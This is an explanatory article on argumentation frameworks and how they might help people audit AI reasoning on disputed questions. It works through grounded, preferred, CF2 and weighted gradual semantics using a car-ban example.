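# Can formal argumentation frameworks help people audit AI reasoning about contested questions?

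## What does it mean to audit an AI's reasoning on a disputed question?

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a record of which ones count against which others. A mathematical rule can then work out which arguments survive. Computer scientists have studied these frameworks since the 1990s, mainly so that software could reason with conflicting information. More recently, they have begun to combine them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) explains why the combination is attractive. Formal argumentation gives people reasoning they can verify, but it used to depend on knowledge that experts entered by hand. Language models handle ordinary text easily, but outsiders struggle to evaluate how they reach their answers. If a model writes the arguments and a separate,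 fixed rule weighs them, readers might get answers they can check and correct.

### Following, finding, relying, challenging

Language models give their reasons in prose. A model asked whether a city should close its centre to private cars will usually write several paragraphs, with considerations on both sides and some kind of recommendation. Many recent models also write out step-by-step working before they answer. Developers introduced this working because it made answers more accurate, and readers have since come to treat it as an explanation. In *Glassbox*, a paper on a chat system that pairs answers with diagrams of their reasoning, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) point out that readers of prose have to pick out the claims and reconstruct how they relate before they can verify anything.

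Auditing an AI's reasoning means following its stated reasons, finding errors in them, deciding how far to rely on the answer, and challenging it where it is wrong. A person can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

Following the reasons means knowing what each step does and what it depends on. This can be hard even when the reasoning is short. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's solutions to short problems, in six written formats, and asked which step led most directly to the answer. The solutions averaged about four steps, but agreement between readers did not exceed 0.37 in any format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

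A reader looking for the faulty step may miss an error or flag a sound step. Someone who objects to everything will catch every mistake, so Lim and colleagues counted false alarms on correct solutions as well as hits on faulty ones.

People deciding how far to rely on the answer can also fail in two ways. They can over-trust, following an AI that is wrong, or under-trust, rejecting an AI that is right. A more convincing explanation may reduce under-trust but increase over-trust. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets appropriate reliance, rather than maximum user acceptance, as the design goal.

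Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues read finished solutions and could not reply to them, so the study did not include the task of challenging an answer. Mirsky and colleagues consider it essential that users can identify assumptions, dispute premises and see how a dispute changes the conclusion. Vasileiou and colleagues give a medical example in which a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. The physician adds an argument the system lacked, that this patient has a contraindication, and the system recalculates and may reverse its advice. An ordinary chatbot given the same objection writes a new answer, and may also change parts of the old one that the objection doesn't affect.

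All four tasks concern the reasons a model states, which may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), readers barely beat chance at identifying which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. An auditor can still assess whether a stated reason is good, because a claim about shop takings, for example, is true or false however the model came to write it.

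### Why a disputed question is harder than a puzzle

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values or both, so there is no agreed answer to check against. Most experiments on how people check AI reasoning use questions with known answers, so that researchers can define exactly what counts as finding an error. Lim and colleagues, for example, took their problems from collections of school arithmetic, factual look-up and logic puzzles. They kept 27 problems that the model had answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they planted a single error in some of the solutions and verified each one by hand.

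The question of whether to ban cars has no answer key, so researchers can't check whether a reader reached the right overall conclusion. If a reader favours a ban after the AI recommended it, researchers can't tell whether the reader judged soundly or trusted the AI too much. They could still test whether readers notice errors in parts of the answer, for example by inserting a false statistic into the argument.

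Readers also bring their own opinions. Few people have a stake in a sum about how far a runner sprints each week, but a shopkeeper, a cyclist and the parent of an asthmatic child may each have made up their minds about cars in the centre long before opening a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) summarises findings from psychology on how people handle such disputes. Faced with evidence against a firm belief, people tend to ignore it or discredit its source (confirmation bias). They often reject arguments that threaten their sense of belonging to a group without engaging with the content (motivated reasoning). Most people are poor at spotting fallacies, especially in arguments for what they already believe. An auditor who likes the car ban will therefore probably scrutinise the argument about lost trade and accept the one about clean air with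 little checking. More arguing doesn't reliably bring people together either. Groups sometimes leave a discussion with more extreme versions of the views they brought to it, and argument can do little to produce consensus when the parties disagree about what counts as evidence.

Disputed questions also mix facts and values. Philosophers distinguish arguments that a claim is true from arguments that someone should do something. "Closure would cut air pollution" is a claim of fact, which measurements could support or undermine. "The city should close its centre" is a recommendation, which measurements cannot establish without some view of what matters. Two residents could agree exactly on how much the air would improve and how much trade would suffer, and still vote differently.

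Mirsky and colleagues argue that different kinds of disagreement need different treatment: uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals for deliberation, and conflicting interests perhaps for negotiation. They add that people can disagree without anyone having made an error, and that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities were favored. On a contested question, then, an auditor must look for wrong steps, as with a puzzle, but also notice where the AI has ranked one good above another and consider whether to agree. It would be misleading to treat that ranking as either a mistake or a fact.

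### Four claims about a car ban

Suppose that a model's paragraphs about the city centre come down to this:

- **C:** The city should close its centre to private cars.
- **S:** Closure would cut air pollution.
- **A:** Shops would lose customers.
- **B:** Trade in comparable cities did not fall after closure.

S supports C, A attacks C, and B attacks A:

```
S --supports--> C <--attacks-- A <--attacks-- B
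```

In the ordinary philosophical sense, an argument consists of premises offered in support of a conclusion. In work on argument graphs, however, each point in the graph counts as an argument, whether it contains a full chain of premises or, as here, a single sentence. One argument supports another when it counts in favour of it, and attacks another when it counts against it.

An argument can attack another without refuting it. B is a reason to doubt A, but a shopkeeper could reasonably reply that the other cities had better trains, or that total trade held up while small shops closed. That reply would be added to the graph as a further argument attacking B. B also doesn't affect C's merits, because it weakens a reason against closing the centre without giving a reason to close it. In four paragraphs of fluent prose, a reader can easily miss this and come away thinking there are two points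 in favour and one against.

### Maps and frameworks

The diagram above could be either of two things, which look the same on the page.

An argument map is an informal diagram of claims joined by support and objection links, with no rule for computing a verdict. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* (Reed, Walton and Macagno, 2007) traces the practice to a tree that the logician Richard Whately printed in a nineteenth-century textbook. In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced much of the vocabulary later used for argument maps, most importantly "warrant", the general principle that justifies the step from a reason to a conclusion.

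Toulmin's idea is useful for contested questions because the warrant often contains unstated value judgments. The step from S to C needs some principle such as "a city should do what cuts pollution, unless the cost is too high". The model's output may omit this principle, and readers who accept every stated fact but reject the conclusion probably reject the principle. A careful mapmaker would add it to the map and leave readers to weigh pollution against cost.

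An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a defined attack relation, and sometimes a support relation, to which a rule for computing verdicts can apply. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied the standard definition. He credited Toulmin with an excellent account of how arguments are built, but thought that nobody had yet explained when an argument is acceptable. His framework is a pair,

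AF = (AR, attacks), where attacks ⊆ AR × AR.

AR is the set of arguments, and the attack relation is a list of ordered pairs, attacker first. For the car ban, AR = {A, B, C, S} and attacks = {(A, C), (B, A)}. Dung's original definition doesn't include support, so S is in the set but appears in no attack pair and does nothing to help C. Later researchers added support as a second relation, which here would contain only the pair (S, C).

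Dung treats an argument as an "abstract entity" and considers only which arguments it attacks and which attack it, not its content. *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later*, a retrospective on his paper, illustrates this with three disputes, about vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice of a drug for a patient. Each has four arguments with the same pattern of attacks. An acceptability semantics, a rule that evaluates arguments using only their attacks, must therefore return the same verdict for all three.

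This abstraction makes the method general, but it also limits what an auditor can learn from a verdict. The rule can establish what follows if B attacks A, but not whether trade in those other cities really held up, whether the cities resemble this one, or whether the model has left out disabled residents who depend on their cars. Mirsky and colleagues write that the formal layer's guarantees depend on the accuracy and completeness of the arguments that go into it, so a person, or at least something other than the rule, has to check those arguments.

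One program may offer both kinds of diagram. Glassbox presents some answers with a Toulmin-style map, which has no numbers, so users interpret it from its structure alone. It presents others with a weighted framework, which it uses to calculate the strength of the main claim.

### Three ingredients, tested separately

A system that answers with an argument graph changes the model's prose in at least three ways, any of which might help or hinder an auditor.

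A formal argumentation framework splits the reasoning into separate claims. For the car ban, this step alone would give the list of four lettered sentences. The framework also draws the claims as a graph, with arrows showing that B bears on A and not directly on C. Finally, it computes a verdict on C, which is either acceptance or rejection, or a strength between 0 and 1.

A system can have some of these ingredients without the others. A numbered list separates the claims but has no drawing, while an argument map has both but no computed verdict. A program could also do the whole calculation out of view and report only the result in one sentence. Each ingredient plausibly serves a different part of the audit. Separate claims may help people find the faulty step, and the drawing may help them follow which claims rest on which others. The computed verdict may help them challenge the reasoning,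 since a change to the graph has a definite effect on the result. But a number beside the conclusion might equally make it seem better supported than it is. Only experiments can decide this, and an experiment on one ingredient does not test the others.

Lim and colleagues compared only written formats, so their study bears on how to divide and order a model's working, but not on pictures or calculated strengths. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested graphs in *Graphionale*. They had a language model build an argument map for each question, presented each map as both text and a graph, and compared the two versions with 204 participants. Because the underlying reasoning was the same, a difference between the groups should come from the presentation. However, the wording changed along with the layout, because the boxes in the graph held condensed phrases and showed the full text only when the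 user hovered over them. *Graphionale* also computes no verdict, so a good result for its graphs would not be evidence that a semantics helps anyone.

A proof that a semantics behaves sensibly doesn't show whether a resident with no training in logic can read the graph. To isolate the effect of the computed verdict, researchers would have to give two groups the same claims in the same drawing and let only one group see the verdict and watch it change. There is also little evidence on complete systems. Vasileiou and colleagues say that new evaluations must answer, among other questions, how easily people can locate and correct mistakes. When Nowak and colleagues described Glassbox, they had not yet tested whether its maps help people detect planted errors.

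## How does a framework decide which arguments stand?

A program that represents the car ban debate as a graph still needs a rule to get from the attacks to a verdict. Dung based his on an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best." A attacks C, the argument for closing the centre, but B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so C stands. Readers can see this with three arguments, but with thirty, some of which attack each other in circles, they need an exact definition of which arguments stand. Researchers have proposed many definitions, which don't always give the same verdict. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin review eleven in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*.

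S, the argument about air pollution, appears in no attack, so it stands whatever happens to the rest. Without it, the framework is

AR = {A, B, C}, attacks = {(B, A), (A, C)}.

### Sets that can defend themselves

Whether one argument stands depends on which others do, so a semantics selects whole sets of arguments. A semantics σ takes a framework AF and returns a collection σ(AF) of subsets of AR. Each set E ∈ σ(AF) is called an *extension* under σ.

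E is *conflict-free* if none of its members attack each other or themselves:

there are no x, y ∈ E with (x, y) ∈ attacks.

{B, C} is conflict-free, and {A, C} is not. But {A} is conflict-free too, although it contains no answer to B's objection. Dung therefore asked for more. E *defends* an argument x if it contains a reply to each of x's attackers:

for every y with (y, x) ∈ attacks, there is a z ∈ E with (z, y) ∈ attacks.

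The set {B} defends C because C's only attacker is A, and B attacks A. Every set defends B, even the empty set ∅, because B has no attackers.

E is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Writing F(E) for the set of all arguments that E defends, this means

E is conflict-free and E ⊆ F(E).

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves or leaving an objection unanswered. The three arguments about the car ban form eight possible sets, of which five are conflict-free: ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. B attacks A, and A attacks C. Neither {A} nor {C} contains an argument that attacks back, so the admissible sets are ∅, {B} and {B, C}.

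Someone who accepts nothing has nothing to defend, so ∅ is always admissible. Dung's semantics differ in how far they go beyond it. A *preferred* extension goes as far as possible. It is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger one:

E is admissible, and there is no admissible E′ with E ⊂ E′.

The *grounded* extension goes only as far as it must. It is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends:

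E = F(E), and E ⊆ E′ for every E′ with E′ = F(E′).

A framework has exactly one grounded extension and one or more preferred extensions, each of which contains the grounded one.

### The car ban, step by step

To find the grounded extension of a finite graph, start with nothing and keep adding whatever the current set defends:

1. F(∅) = {B}. Nothing attacks B, so B needs no defence.
2. F({B}) = {B, C}. B attacks A, which is C's only attacker, so B defends C.
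3. F({B, C}) = {B, C}. Nothing changes, so the calculation stops.

B attacks A, so A is rejected and C, which A attacks, is reinstated. The grounded extension is therefore {B, C}. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, call this three-argument pattern simple reinstatement.

The same calculation can be done with labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. Baroni and colleagues describe a way to number the labelled arguments, which here gives B the number 1, A 2 and C 3. Each label follows from labels with lower numbers, so a reader can check the verdict one argument at a time, starting from an argument that nothing attacks.

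Preferred semantics gives the same answer, since {B, C} is the largest of the three admissible sets. Stable semantics, another of Dung's definitions, also gives this answer. It requires a conflict-free set to attack every argument outside it. Dung proved that any finite graph without cycles, meaning that no chain of attacks leads from an argument back to itself, has a single extension that is grounded, preferred and stable. Among the eleven semantics that Baroni and colleagues review, only the "naive" one gives a different answer about the car ban. It returns every conflict-free set to which no argument can be added without creating a conflict, regardless of which way the attacks point, so it allows {A} as well as {B, C}.

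All these semantics treat B and C as equals once both are accepted, although B faced no objection and C had to be defended. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) contrast them with ranking semantics, most of which place B above C, and consider both approaches rational.

### Two reports that disagree

Suppose that the model adds another argument:

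- **D:** Trade in comparable cities rose after closure.

D attacks A, as B does. Whether D also conflicts with B depends on the wording. Trade that rose did not fall, so B as written is compatible with D. But suppose that B summarises a report that trade stayed level. Then B and D can't both be right, and each attacks the other:

```
B --attacks--> D        D --attacks--> B
B --attacks--> A        D --attacks--> A
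A --attacks--> C
```

Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅, and the grounded extension is empty. All four arguments are undecided rather than rejected, because no accepted argument attacks any of them. C is no longer accepted because the model added a second answer to the objection against it. If the model had drawn no attacks between B and D, grounded semantics would have accepted B, D and C. Someone has to decide whether two sentences conflict before any semantics can run, and here that decision determines whether C is accepted.

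Preferred semantics handles the conflict differently. The set {B} is admissible because B attacks D in return, and it still defends C. The same is true of {D}. The preferred extensions are {B, C} and {D, C}. C is in both, so it is reinstated whichever of the two reports is right. Guillaume and colleagues call this pattern floating reinstatement.

It isn't obvious which semantics treats this case better. One reason to favour preferred semantics is that the council doesn't need to know whether trade stayed level or rose, since either finding answers the worry that shops would lose customers. But if two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Trade might have fallen. The graph contains no argument that it did, so preferred semantics considers only positions that include B or D.

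There is also a technical reason for caution. The two preferred extensions share only C, but {C} is not admissible, because C needs B or D to defend it against A. Baroni and colleagues discuss a compromise called ideal semantics, which accepts the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. On this graph that set is empty, so ideal semantics gives the same result as grounded semantics.

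The best verdict probably depends on why B and D conflict. They give good joint evidence against A if they are sound surveys that disagree only about the size of a gain, but very little if each shows that the other's data are worthless. The framework represents both situations with the same pair of arrows, so it gives the same verdict in both.

### Three reports in a ring

Now replace B and D with three reports, P, Q and R. All of them find that trade held up, so all of them attack A. But P criticises Q's data, Q criticises R's, and R criticises P's:

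```
P --attacks--> Q --attacks--> R --attacks--> P
P, Q and R each attack A
A --attacks--> C
```

Suppose someone accepts P. P defeats Q, R's only attacker, so R should stand as well. But R attacks P. Starting from Q or R leads to the same contradiction. No report can defend itself, so the only admissible set is the empty set, and both grounded and preferred semantics leave every argument undecided, including C.

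CF2 semantics, which Baroni and Giacomin introduced with a colleague in the 2000s, does reach a verdict. It drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves and works through the graph in the direction of the attacks:

1. Divide the arguments into groups, so that within each group a chain of attacks leads from every argument to every other. Here P, Q and R form one group, and A and C each form a group of their own.
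2. Start with a group that no other group attacks, and choose a largest possible conflict-free set from it. Any two of the reports conflict, so this means choosing one of them.
3. Delete any arguments in later groups that the chosen arguments attack, then repeat the procedure on what remains. Whichever report wins, A goes, and C is left with no attacker.

The CF2 extensions are {P, C}, {Q, C} and {R, C}. All of them contain C, and none contains A.

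| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A, A attacks C | {B, C}: C accepted | {B, C}: C accepted | {B, C}: C accepted |
| The same with D added, in conflict with B | ∅: C undecided | {B, C}, {D, C}: C accepted | {B, C}, {D, C}: C accepted |
| P, Q and R in a ring, all attacking A | ∅: C undecided | ∅: C undecided | {P, C}, {Q, C}, {R, C}: C accepted |

The main argument for CF2 is that the number of reports in the ring shouldn't matter. With four reports, each criticising the next, preferred semantics accepts either the first and third or the second and fourth. Both choices defeat A, so C is accepted, whereas with three reports C was undecided. Baroni and colleagues note that the philosopher John Pollock considered this unequal treatment of odd and even cycles a problem.

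The objection to CF2 is that it accepts P while R's criticism of P goes unanswered. CF2 can also go wrong where preferred semantics does not. *SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) shows this with a ring of six arguments, each attacking the next. The natural solution is to accept every other argument, and preferred semantics returns the two ways of doing so. CF2 returns these and three more extensions, one of which contains only the first and fourth arguments. That extension leaves out the third argument, although its only attacker, the second, is attacked by the accepted first argument. Cramer and van der Torre designed another semantics, SCF2, to avoid such results, drawing partly on experiments about which semantics match people's judgments.

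The ring of three is a bigger problem for stable semantics. No conflict-free set attacks every argument outside it, so there are no stable extensions and no verdict on any argument. Dung didn't take this as evidence of a badly built graph. He compared it to a love triangle in which each person prefers the next, so no couple is stable. An accurate model of such a situation will have no stable extension.

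### In every extension, or only in some

If a semantics returns several extensions, a program needs another rule to get a single verdict on each argument. There are two common choices, both of which assume that at least one extension exists. *Sceptical* acceptance requires an argument to be in all of them:

x ∈ E for every E ∈ σ(AF).

*Credulous* acceptance requires it to be in at least one:

x ∈ E for some E ∈ σ(AF).

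In the graph with B and D, preferred semantics accepts C sceptically, B and D only credulously, and A in neither sense. Credulously accepted arguments may conflict with each other. A screen that marked both B and D as "accepted" would be correct in the credulous sense, but readers could easily conclude that trade both stayed level and rose.

The words "sceptical" and "credulous" can cause confusion because they also describe whole semantics. Dung calls grounded semantics "skeptical" and preferred semantics "credulous". C is therefore sceptically accepted under the "credulous" preferred semantics but isn't accepted under the "skeptical" grounded semantics. Under grounded semantics, sceptical and credulous acceptance coincide because there is only one extension.

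"Not accepted" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either rejected or undecided. In the original car ban example, grounded semantics rejects A because an accepted argument attacks it. After D is added, A is undecided. A program that lists only accepted arguments leaves A out both times, so a reader can't tell whether the worry about lost trade has been answered or is still open.

When a dispute is more evenly balanced, the outcome can depend entirely on whether sceptical or credulous acceptance is used. The 25-year retrospective on Dung's paper gives an example about vaccination. One argument is for vaccination programmes because they save lives, and another is against them because independent sources report serious side effects. Major medical organisations call those sources unreliable for lack of scientific evidence, and the sources call the organisations unreliable because of conflicts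 of interest. The two arguments about vaccination attack each other, as do the two about reliability, and the medical organisations' argument also attacks the one about side effects.

The grounded extension is empty, and there are three preferred extensions, two favouring vaccination and one opposing it. Every argument is in at least one of the three and none is in all of them, so credulous acceptance accepts every argument and sceptical acceptance accepts none. The three extensions do show which positions are coherent, so they could serve as a record of the disagreement. But the framework doesn't represent the strength of the evidence behind each charge of unreliability, which is what most readers would want to know.

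### What an auditor can check

Guillaume and colleagues contrast classical logic, which has one standard of correct reasoning, with formal argumentation, which has "multiple competing norms". Two programs could apply their rules correctly to the same graph with B and D and still disagree about closing the city centre. An auditor who sees only "C: accepted" can't tell whether the program calculated correctly without knowing the semantics and, if it can return several extensions, whether an accepted argument must be in all of them or just one.

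With that information, anyone willing to work through the definitions can check the verdict. If a program that is supposed to use grounded semantics accepts C in the graph with B and D, it has made a mistake. The check doesn't establish that grounded semantics was the right choice. Cramer and van der Torre (2023) write in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* that the choice depends on the intended application. A council that wants to act only on arguments with an undisputed defence has reason to use grounded semantics, but if it must decide this year, it may find that grounded semantics returns "undecided" too often to be useful.

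Some verdicts are easier to check than others. A program can show that C is credulously accepted under preferred semantics by displaying just one admissible set that contains C, such as {B, C}, because Dung proved that every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. The reader then checks that each attack on the set has a reply. Sceptical acceptance is harder to confirm, since the reader must also know that the program hasn't missed an extension that leaves C out. Grounded acceptance is the safest to rely on if the choice of semantics is in dispute, because every argument in the grounded extension is also in every preferred, stable and CF2 extension.

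An auditor can often ignore much of the graph. Under grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics, the verdict on an argument depends only on its attackers, their attackers, and so on. To check the verdict on A, an auditor can skip every other objection to C. Cramer and van der Torre call this property directionality and point out that stable semantics lacks it. Under stable semantics, three arguments about parking permits that attack each other in a ring, with no attackers from outside it, would remove the verdict on the shops, even if the two topics were unconnected.

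Even a carefully checked calculation relies on an assumption about the graph. Guillaume and colleagues explain that researchers generally assume a framework contains every argument and attack relevant to the arguments it evaluates. The semantics treats an argument without attackers as if there were no good objection to it.

In Dung's opening example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government refuses to recognise his, and the other makes the same complaint. These arguments attack each other, so neither side wins. Then the first speaker calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would excuse his own side's refusal. Nothing in the graph attacks this accusation, so grounded semantics accepts it, whether or not it is true, and reinstates the first speaker's original complaint, which decides the dispute in his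 favour.

B has the same advantage in the original car ban example. Adding the shopkeeper's reply about better trains would defeat B, reinstate A and reverse the verdict on C.

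## How are weighted arguments for and against turned into a score?

Dung's semantics ignore support between arguments and differences in the strength of attacks, both of which most people would want to count in the car ban debate. Support from S, the argument about clean air, does nothing for C, and an unanswered rumour defeats an argument just as an unanswered survey does. Weighted frameworks count support as well as attack, and give each argument a number instead of a label such as "accepted" or "rejected".

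### Starting scores and final strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, has four parts:

QBAF = (AR, attacks, supports, τ).

AR and attacks mean the same as before. Supports is a second list of ordered pairs, and no pair may appear in both lists. The function τ gives every argument a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is its strength before any other argument affects it. A *gradual semantics* σ then gives every argument x a final strength σ(x), also from 0 to 1. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use these definitions in a system that labels a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5. They chose that cut-off because it suited the task, and did not test or tune it.

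Suppose the four arguments about the car ban have these base scores:

- **C** (close the centre): 0.5
- **S** (pollution would fall): 0.7
- **A** (shops would lose customers): 0.8
- **B** (trade held up elsewhere): 0.6

A base score may stand for how certain an argument's premises are, how well they support the conclusion, how important the value behind the argument is, or how trustworthy its source is (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018, *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*). So 0.7 for S could mean that pollution would probably fall or that clean air matters a good deal, and a resident who wants to dispute the score needs to know which. The scores might come from a source's track record, from votes or, in many AI systems, from the language model itself.

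The final strengths aren't probabilities either. Gradual semantics need not obey the rules of probability, as Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*. A strength of 0.69 for C doesn't mean there is a 69% chance that closing the centre is right.

### Three formulas for the same graph

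All three semantics below first combine the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, then move the argument's base score up or down accordingly. In a graph without cycles, the calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores. Here those are B (0.6) and S (0.7). A is scored next, followed by C.

**DF-QuAD.** Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, published this method in 2016 to support decisions on "wicked" problems, which have no clear right answer. For an argument with base score τ, attackers of strength a₁, …, aₙ and supporters of strength s₁, …, sₘ, let

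vₐ = 1 − (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₙ),
vₛ = 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₘ),

with vₐ or vₛ equal to 0 if there are no attackers or no supporters. Then

σ = τ − τ(vₐ − vₛ) if vₐ ≥ vₛ,
σ = τ + (1 − τ)(vₛ − vₐ) if vₛ > vₐ.

For the car ban:

1. A = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
2. C = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.32) = 0.69.

**Quadratic Energy.** Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, describes three forces on each argument. Attackers push its strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and a kind of gravity pulls it back to its base score. The final strength is the point at which the forces balance. The method adds up strengths instead of multiplying:

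E = (s₁ + … + sₘ) − (a₁ + … + aₙ),
h(z) = max(z, 0)² / (1 + max(z, 0)²),
σ = τ + (1 − τ) h(E) − τ h(−E).

For the car ban:

1. For A, E = −0.6 and h(0.6) = 0.36/1.36 ≈ 0.265, so A ≈ 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.265 ≈ 0.588.
2. For C, E ≈ 0.7 − 0.588 = 0.112 and h(0.112) ≈ 0.012, so C ≈ 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.012 ≈ 0.506.

**Euler-based semantics.** This formula comes from a 2017 conference paper, Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Evaluation of Arguments in Weighted Bipolar Graphs*, which their 2018 article extends. It uses the same sum E, but as an exponent of Euler's number e ≈ 2.718:

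σ = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τeᴱ).

It applies to graphs without cycles in which every base score is below 1. For the car ban:

1. For A, E = −0.6, so A = 1 − 0.36 / (1 + 0.8e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.750.
2. For C, E ≈ 0.7 − 0.750 = −0.050, so C ≈ 1 − 0.75 / (1 + 0.5e^(−0.050)) ≈ 0.492.

The 2018 article replaces e with 2, which gives C a strength of 0.493 instead.

| Semantics | Final strength of A | Final strength of C | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
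|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.320 | 0.690 | Close the centre |
| Quadratic Energy | 0.588 | 0.506 | Close the centre |
| Euler-based | 0.750 | 0.492 | Don't close it |

The arguments, links and base scores are identical in all three rows. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool in which a language model builds a QBAF and the user chooses one of these three semantics in the settings. On a graph like this one, changing that setting would reverse the advice.

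### Why the verdict reverses

C starts at 0.5 and has one supporter and one attacker. Under all three formulas, it therefore finishes above 0.5 if S is stronger than A and below 0.5 if A is stronger. S stays at 0.7, so the verdict depends on whether B's attack lowers A from 0.8 to below 0.7.

Under DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 0.6 removes 60% of the base score of an argument that has no supporters, and an attacker of strength 1 removes all of it. A's score therefore falls to 0.32.

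Quadratic Energy squares the attacker's strength, which weakens attacks of less than full strength. Since h(1) = 0.5, a single attacker can at most halve an argument's strength. C's strength barely changes because squaring reduces S's lead over A from 0.112 to about 0.012. With DF-QuAD, the same lead would have given C a strength of 0.556.

A's score can fall much less under the Euler-based formula. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2019) shows that this formula can never take an argument's score below the square of its base score. For A, that limit is 0.64, and lowering it even to 0.7 would take attackers with a combined strength of about 1.39. With B as the only attacker, A stays above 0.72 however close B's base score is to 1, so C stays below 0.5.

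Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics both score the car ban as nearly a tie. Their values are only 0.014 apart, but they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the verdicts differ. The values 0.506 and 0.690 get the same verdict, although the second, from DF-QuAD, represents much more support for C. If a program shows only the verdict, readers can't see how close or far apart the values are.

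### Changing one score

Suppose a shopkeeper reads B, points out that the other cities had much better trains, and lowers its base score from 0.6 to 0.3. Under DF-QuAD, the change travels up the graph like this:

1. B falls from 0.6 to 0.3.
2. B now removes less from A, which rises from 0.32 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56.
3. The stronger A cancels more of S, so C falls from 0.69 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.56) = 0.57.

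S doesn't change, because no path leads from B to S. The shopkeeper could also leave B's base score alone and add the point about trains as a new argument attacking B. If the new argument had a base score of 0.5, it would reduce B to 0.3 and have the same effect on C. This reply only weakens the case for closure here, whereas under grounded semantics it defeats B and reverses the verdict.

The other two formulas respond differently to the same edit. This table gives the final strength of C for several base scores of B:

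| Base score of B | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.484 |
| 0.3 | 0.570 | 0.499 | 0.488 |
| 0.6 | 0.690 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.495 |

Lowering B's score to 0.3 reverses the verdict under Quadratic Energy, where the threshold is about 0.38. Under DF-QuAD, B's score has to fall below 0.125. Under the Euler-based semantics, no score for B changes the verdict, although every change moves C's score slightly. Someone who tests whether B matters by moving a slider could reasonably conclude that it matters a great deal under DF-QuAD and hardly at all under the Euler-based semantics.

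Freedman and colleagues say that one advantage of their approach is that changes to the graph measurably affect the output. In DF-QuAD, however, if one attacker of an argument already has strength 1, then vₐ = 1 and further attackers make no difference. A resident could therefore add a sound new objection without changing the score.

### Two reports that attack each other

When the conflicting trade reports B and D attacked each other as well as A, grounded semantics left C undecided. A QBAF can instead give C a graded strength. The strengths of B and D depend on each other, so neither can be calculated first, but a program can start with the base scores and update all the strengths repeatedly until they settle.

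If B and D both start at 0.6, DF-QuAD's formula moves each to 0.24, then to 0.456, and eventually to 0.375. Together they reduce A to about 0.31, and C ends at 0.694. The two contradictory reports therefore help C almost exactly as much as B did alone. As before, whether C's score is too high depends on why the reports conflict.

Sometimes the strengths never settle. If B and D both start at 1, one update takes both to 0 and the next takes both back to 1. Potyka proposes changing strengths gradually rather than in jumps, which in this case brings both reports to 0.5. Making a semantics more cautious can also stop the alternation, but he finds that this limits how far arguments can move from their base scores. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, report that gradual updating has worked in every known problem case, though there is no proof that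 it always will. More recently, Wang and Shen, in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, have proposed a different kind of semantics designed to converge on graphs with cycles.

### Principles for judging a formula

Since the formulas disagree, researchers have tried to state what any sensible one should do. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, define four such principles for graphs that have attacks but no supports or base scores, and tested whether people follow them:

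- **Void precedence:** an argument without attackers is stronger than any argument with one, so B should be stronger than A.
- **Maximality:** an argument without attackers has the highest possible strength, so B should get 1.
- **Anonymity:** only the pattern of attacks matters, so a dispute about school uniforms with the same arrows should get the same ranking as the car ban.
- **Independence:** arguments in an unconnected part of the graph make no difference, so a quarrel about parking permits shouldn't affect how A compares with C.

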